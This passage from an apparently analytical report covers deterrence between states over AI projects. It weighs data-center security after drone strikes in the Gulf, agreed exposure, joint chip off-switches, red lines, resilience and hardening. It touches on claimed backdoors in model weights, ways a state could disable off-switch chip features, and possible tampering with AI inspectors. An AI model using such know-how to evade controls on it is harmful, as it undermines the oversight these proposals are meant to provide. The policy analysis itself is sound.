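AWS advised its customers in the region to move their work elsewhere and began replacing damaged equipment in the UAE. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) found owners asking about guards, biometric checkpoints and robot dogs, and some building their own substations. One company that sells them security services reported "an incredible uptick" in inquiries, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. These measures may stop intruders,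 but they would do almost nothing against missiles. Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor quoted in the article, says there is little a data center can do to protect itself from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet.

The FBI increased its contact with data-center owners, and a congressional subcommittee heard calls for more federal help. But at the end of April the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new security requirements for data centers. During a partial government shutdown, the federal cybersecurity agency had stopped its work on how data-center failures might spread to hospitals and other services.

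Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS commentary, wants Washington to declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. She would leave the list of companies vague and have the government meet the first test of the policy with "decisive force". Her proposal is very close to Khoja's "effective hardening". But the Gulf strikes suggest that a threat of war does little to protect a data center once the war has begun.

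There is less evidence about insurers. Harding recommends that the government check whether existing policies fail to cover acts of war and, if so, consider acting as a backup insurer. This could determine whether private companies keep building after an attack, as the strike model assumes.

The UAE is an early test of whether they will. It planned a 5 GW AI campus, with OpenAI expected to take a fifth of the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the plans have stalled and that OpenAI had not signed a lease more than a year after the May 2025 announcement. The war may have made investors more cautious, but about ten months of that delay came before the first drone hit a data center.

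The Emirati government is revising its plans. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report from September 2026, says it is considering dispersed sites, underground construction and blast-resistant buildings, and may also build drone defences. If burying the full 5 GW tripled construction costs, it would add about $120 billion on the earlier rough estimates. The UAE has not yet shown that it will pay for this, and no large data center designed after the strikes could have opened in the six months since. So far, the evidence for a move toward protection and dispersal consists mainly of plans and security contracts.

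The UAE is considering underground data centers because Iranian drones hit the ones above ground. Even these plans weaken Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a state which hardens its AI projects after warnings confirms its belligerent intentions. If other countries follow the UAE's example, a rival will find it harder to tell whether a bunker is meant to protect a bid for superintelligence or ordinary services such as a bank's website.

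## Policy designs that keep, replace or end the vulnerability

The UAE's plans are a reaction to being attacked. Researchers have proposed more deliberate policies, which differ most in what a state would have to leave exposed and how much they would require of its rival.

| Design | What must stay exposed | Who must agree | If one side cheats | Danger while it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
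| Agreed exposure | Data centers, and laboratories' computers | Both sides | Rivals would probably see a bunker, but might miss better cybersecurity | Low at first, since data centers are exposed already |
| Inspection and joint off-switches | The controls on the chips, and information about their use | Both sides and the chipmakers | Hidden chips keep running | Moderate, because sabotage has to remain possible until the switches work |
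| Earlier red lines | Chip factories or large clusters of chips | Nobody, if threats are enough | Rivals have years to respond | High if existing clusters already exceed the limit |
| Resilience | Nothing | Both sides for the pledges, nobody for the protection | An attack does limited damage | Low only if rivals expect gradual progress |
| Hardening, secrecy and retaliation | Nothing | Nobody | There is no agreement to break | Highest, unless rivals believe the threat from the start |

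### Agreed exposure

Under agreed exposure, states would leave their data centers unfortified, put them in remote places, and secure them against terrorists but not against superpowers, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Much of this would require little change, because the data centers already stand in the open and a rival would probably notice a bunker being built in time to object.

Security is harder to set at the right level. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI write that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for governments to watch and disrupt each other's projects. On RAND's five-level scale, that probably means stopping at SL3 or SL4.

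Suppose each layer of security stops a terrorist group 90% of the time and a superpower's intelligence service 10% of the time. With three independent layers, the terrorists get through once in 1,000 attempts and the superpower 73% of the time. That 73% is below the 90% that sabotage needed in the basic deterrence model, but two separate attempts would raise the superpower's chance of succeeding at least once to about 93%. Calibrated security is therefore possible in principle, provided the laboratory doesn't learn too much from the first attempt.

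The right level of security would keep changing, though. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves warn that AI could give small groups the abilities of skilled hackers. Keeping out a terrorist group in 2030 might take security that would have troubled a superpower in 2025. Superpowers will have better AI too, so they may stay ahead of such groups, but nobody can know in advance by how much. A laboratory also cannot choose which governments get in. If Chinese intelligence can break in, Russia or North Korea may be able to as well. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how states could expose AI projects to sabotage by "the right actors".

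In their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues mostly recommend ordinary security measures, such as several layers of defence, better background checks, help from intelligence agencies, limiting access to model weights to staff who need it, and closing the blinds during internal presentations. Keeping out a superpower would be far more disruptive. They say that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that a company would have to remove these researchers before moving everyone else to an isolated site. They also think that the public release of a dangerous model could be a much greater threat than its theft by a superpower, because terrorists could use it and nobody could take it back.

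One of their suggestions works against the design. A company could announce, truthfully or not, that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, so a state that stole and used the weights might expose itself to attack. But a rival that cannot trust a stolen model cannot easily use theft to catch up, and theft is one of the least violent ways to narrow a capability gap.

Security may be easier to calibrate by the type of attack than by the attacker. A developer could guard its weights as well as possible while leaving its buildings and power supply exposed. Terrorists would then struggle to steal the model, and a superpower could still halt the project. However, a government with no covert option might use missiles instead.

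The main objection to agreed exposure is that nobody can verify its security terms. A laboratory could quietly improve its cybersecurity and truthfully say that it was worried about thieves. Its rival might not discover that sabotage no longer works until it tries. Remote sites also have a drawback, because making an attack less harmful makes it easier to order. In the earlier timing example, this could bring the expected loss from an attack below 25, the threshold for attacking during hardening.

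### Inspection and joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues list four ways to make MAIM more stable. The four cover two tasks, and a state can do each task alone or with other states.

| Task | One state alone | States together |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a project is doing | Espionage | Verification |
| Stopping it | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

They do not explain how a joint off-switch would work, but in a passage on smuggling they describe chip features from which states might build one. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to arrive from several known places. It could also need a new digital signature periodically to keep running, connect only to approved chips, and require separate permission for training.

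A joint version might require signatures from two governments. For example, the United States would sign each month for the chips in China's declared data centers, and China would do the same for American ones. If either refused, the other's chips would stop when the last signature expired. A government could halt a dangerous project without damaging anything and let it resume the next day. Owners could protect their buildings as well as they liked, since nobody would need to attack them.

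This would let a rival government shut down the AI that banks and hospitals use by refusing to sign, for example during a trade dispute. If a shutdown instead needed both signatures, the state running the dangerous project could block it. States could limit the switch to training, but much of an intelligence recursion would run on inference, as ordinary AI services do.

A government might also disable the switches. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the chip features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to be perfect. A smuggler usually has limited expertise, but a superpower has data centers full of chips, years to study them, and perhaps the factory that made them. If it managed to disable the switches, its rival would need sabotage again. Joint off-switches could therefore reduce the need for physical exposure but not eliminate it.

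Undeclared chips would have no switch to disable them. Barnett and Scher use "breakout time" to mean how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Other states have to detect the violation and respond within that time. Suppose a forbidden project would take six months using all of a country's chips. If the country hid a tenth of them, the project would take five years on those alone. But if its software's efficiency tripled every year, the project would take only about 20 months. Annual inspections might still catch it, but other states would have much less time to respond.

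States could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers or chip production. Barnett and Scher compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed some of their warships. Dismantling would work less well once AI systems could automate AI research, because breakout might then be very fast even with few chips. States might have to delete those systems, and it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

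Even imperfect inspections would be valuable. In the earlier example of false alarms, only 31% of analysts' alarms were correct. If inspections caught 95% of the real bids and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless build-ups, 84% of the alarms would be correct.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do these inspections, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was following the rules, whereas a human inspector might learn secrets and pass them on. Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, which may be difficult if the host fears that it is spying and the other side fears that the host has tampered with it.

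Some parts of a system that would let two hostile governments switch off each other's AI already existed in 2025. Nvidia's H100 chips had secure areas that companies used to protect their data, and nuclear inspectors used cameras that reveal tampering. But building the whole system is a much larger undertaking. Barnett and Scher's survey lists the features an effective off-switch would need as a research question. They also use "off-switch" more broadly, to include the laws and institutions needed to halt AI development.

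It is also unclear how states would come to accept inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to help. Abecassis argues in his essay for MIRI that a state which cannot yet identify dangerous projects would have to threaten something broader, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He says such blackmail seems unprecedented and that states have reason to resist it. A voluntary treaty would avoid this problem, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would break a treaty with no threat of force behind it. If so, states would have to remain open to sabotage while they set up inspections to replace it.

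### Earlier red lines

MIRI's Abecassis would prefer to draw the red line at advanced chip production or at the concentration of compute needed for frontier AI. He begins his essay with a more drastic proposal. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI, in which member countries would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Abecassis points out that any such plan assumes states can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress in time.

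Factories for advanced chips are a good candidate to replace data centers as the vulnerable target, because they are large, expensive and hard to hide. Judging by the strike model, states could then tolerate buried data centers as long as the chip factories stayed exposed.

A line based on concentrations of compute is more awkward. If states limited the power of each site, a developer could build more sites and train one model across them, so the limit would have to cover a country's total compute or the connections between its sites. Companies have already built data centers of around a gigawatt, and a strict limit might require them to dismantle some. Owners would probably resist losing an existing data center much more than a planned one.

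The biggest drawback is what states would give up. MAIM's main red line leaves ordinary AI alone, but Abecassis accepts that his earlier lines would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. In the deterrence model, suppose holding back is worth b instead of 0. Sabotage then deters a state only when

q > (G − b)/(G + L).

With G at 9 and L at 1, q had to exceed 0.9. If obeying the stricter rule leaves the state 0.5 worse off, b is −0.5 and q must exceed 0.95. The threat may also be less believable, because a rival would have to risk war over a factory whose chips might run only business software.

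But the formula also supports another of Abecassis's suggestions, combining threats with believable promises to share the benefits of AI. If sharing made holding back worth 2, q would only have to exceed 0.7. States could then deter each other with less reliable sabotage, and so with less exposure. Such promises face the problem Fearon identified, since a state that had built a superintelligence might no longer need to keep them.

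Abecassis also asks why states do not already go beyond export controls and use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. One plausible answer is that governments do not yet believe AI is dangerous enough. If so, his proposal has a serious problem, because its earlier red lines require governments to act years before they would need to under MAIM.

### Resilience

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also learn as much as it could about Chinese AI, keep investing enough not to fall decisively behind, and make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to damage. For the AI industry, that means hiding, dispersing and hardening facilities, defending them actively and building in spare capacity.

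Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little to rely on the promises alone, so the protection is supposed to make breaking them pointless. In RAND's mathematical game, sabotage would still be the better choice after a promise, but not if protection made it fail often enough. Much of the protective work would also help against terrorists, criminals and AI systems that cause harm by themselves, which Mazarr considers more likely dangers than a sudden shift in power.

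If both countries adopted the plan, each would want to see more of the other's AI work while hiding more of its own, and these goals conflict. A country could perhaps hide where its chips were and still disclose what it was using them for, but its rival would have trouble checking the disclosure.

The larger problem is that the plan depends on gradual progress. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, its rival's data centers might be of little use even if they were safe from attack. Mazarr argues that even a very capable AI would take years to produce a decisive advantage, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make things. He concedes that leaders who expect faster change might still attack, and that a single profound threshold could alter his assessment. An intelligence recursion is an obvious candidate for such a threshold.

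Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They don't present this as a way to win the race or to slow it. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller said that most of their argument applies to any much more advanced AI, whether or not it is a single general system. Frelinger worried that expectations about AGI could make countries behave unpredictably.

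The countermeasures could matter more than the bunkers. If a rival's AI found a way to track submarines, for example, a country that could quickly hide them again would have much less to fear. In the deterrence model, this reduces G, the prize for developing the AI first. If G falls from 9 to 1, the probability that sabotage succeeds, q, only has to exceed 0.5. Protecting data centers lowers q, but good countermeasures lower the level q has to exceed. They also give a frightened government less reason to attack.

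*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a blog review of the strategy, contains several objections, though it deserves some caution because it is anonymous and second-hand. China might interpret the hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. Dispersal, spare capacity and the new government agencies the review describes might be expensive. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet expect them to notice dangerous applications in time. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because a country usually has to test, build and deploy a weapon, which gives its rivals more to observe than research does.

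The review's best objection is that a self-improving AI could produce new threats faster than anyone could counter them. A system for tracking submarines would take years to build, but a cyberweapon might be ready as soon as an AI had written it.

Resilience also does little to stop a country from building an AI that it cannot control. Barnett and Scher make a similar point about MAIM, arguing that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek dominance over each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. If both had protected their projects well, neither could easily stop the other from making that mistake.

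### Hardening, secrecy and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney sketch a more confrontational course for the United States, combining hardening and secrecy with a commitment to massive retaliation. This would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory, whereas accepting MAIM might lock in the current balance of power. It would need no agreement with China, and a president would avoid being accused of giving in to blackmail. Wildeford and Delaney think that accusation could prevent a settlement even if one were wise.

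The secrecy conflicts with the threat of massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney want an enemy to be unsure where to strike and how the United States would respond, but such a threat deters best when the enemy has no doubt about the response. A government also can't easily warn rivals away from a data center whose existence it denies. It could threaten retaliation for an attack on any AI facility in the country, but it would then be committing itself to a major war over some fairly minor damage.

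A rival would probably test that promise with covert sabotage. In the earlier example of effective hardening, a rival attacked only when the chance of retaliation was below 9%. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that investigators will identify it, and a 30% chance that the United States will then carry out the threat. The chance of retaliation is then 9%, so the rival would attack if it thought either chance was slightly lower.

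A project of the necessary scale would also be hard to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites would easily spot a government superintelligence project in the American desert, and that China would not simply wait for it to finish.

The transition would be very dangerous, because the United States would be signaling to China both that it might try to win outright and that China's chance to stop it was disappearing. A threat of retaliation could offset this danger, but only if China believed it from the beginning, while the data centers were still exposed.

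Wildeford and Delaney defend this admittedly risky course only by comparing it with an uncoordinated version of MAIM. That comparison is fair if talks have failed, but the course looks much worse if inspections are still possible, because a country that hides its projects would probably have to refuse them.

### What governments have said

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have adopted any of these designs. Apart from wartime threats such as Iran's, no government is known to have said in 2025 or 2026 that it would attack a rival's AI data centers, or to have promised not to. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for data centers that could resist attacks by the most capable states, but these were for military and intelligence work.

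In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed on something narrower, declaring that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) presents this as a modest foundation for later talks on restraint in AI. The declaration does not limit AI development or mention sabotage. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, but neither is publicly known to have used it to discuss attacking or protecting data centers.

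Both governments have reasons not to say whether they would attack data centers. A threat would encourage the other side to harden its data centers, and a promise not to attack would give up leverage. The United States has long been deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan, and Abecassis uses this as an example of deterrence. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that under MAIM each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and neither government has publicly made its position clear.
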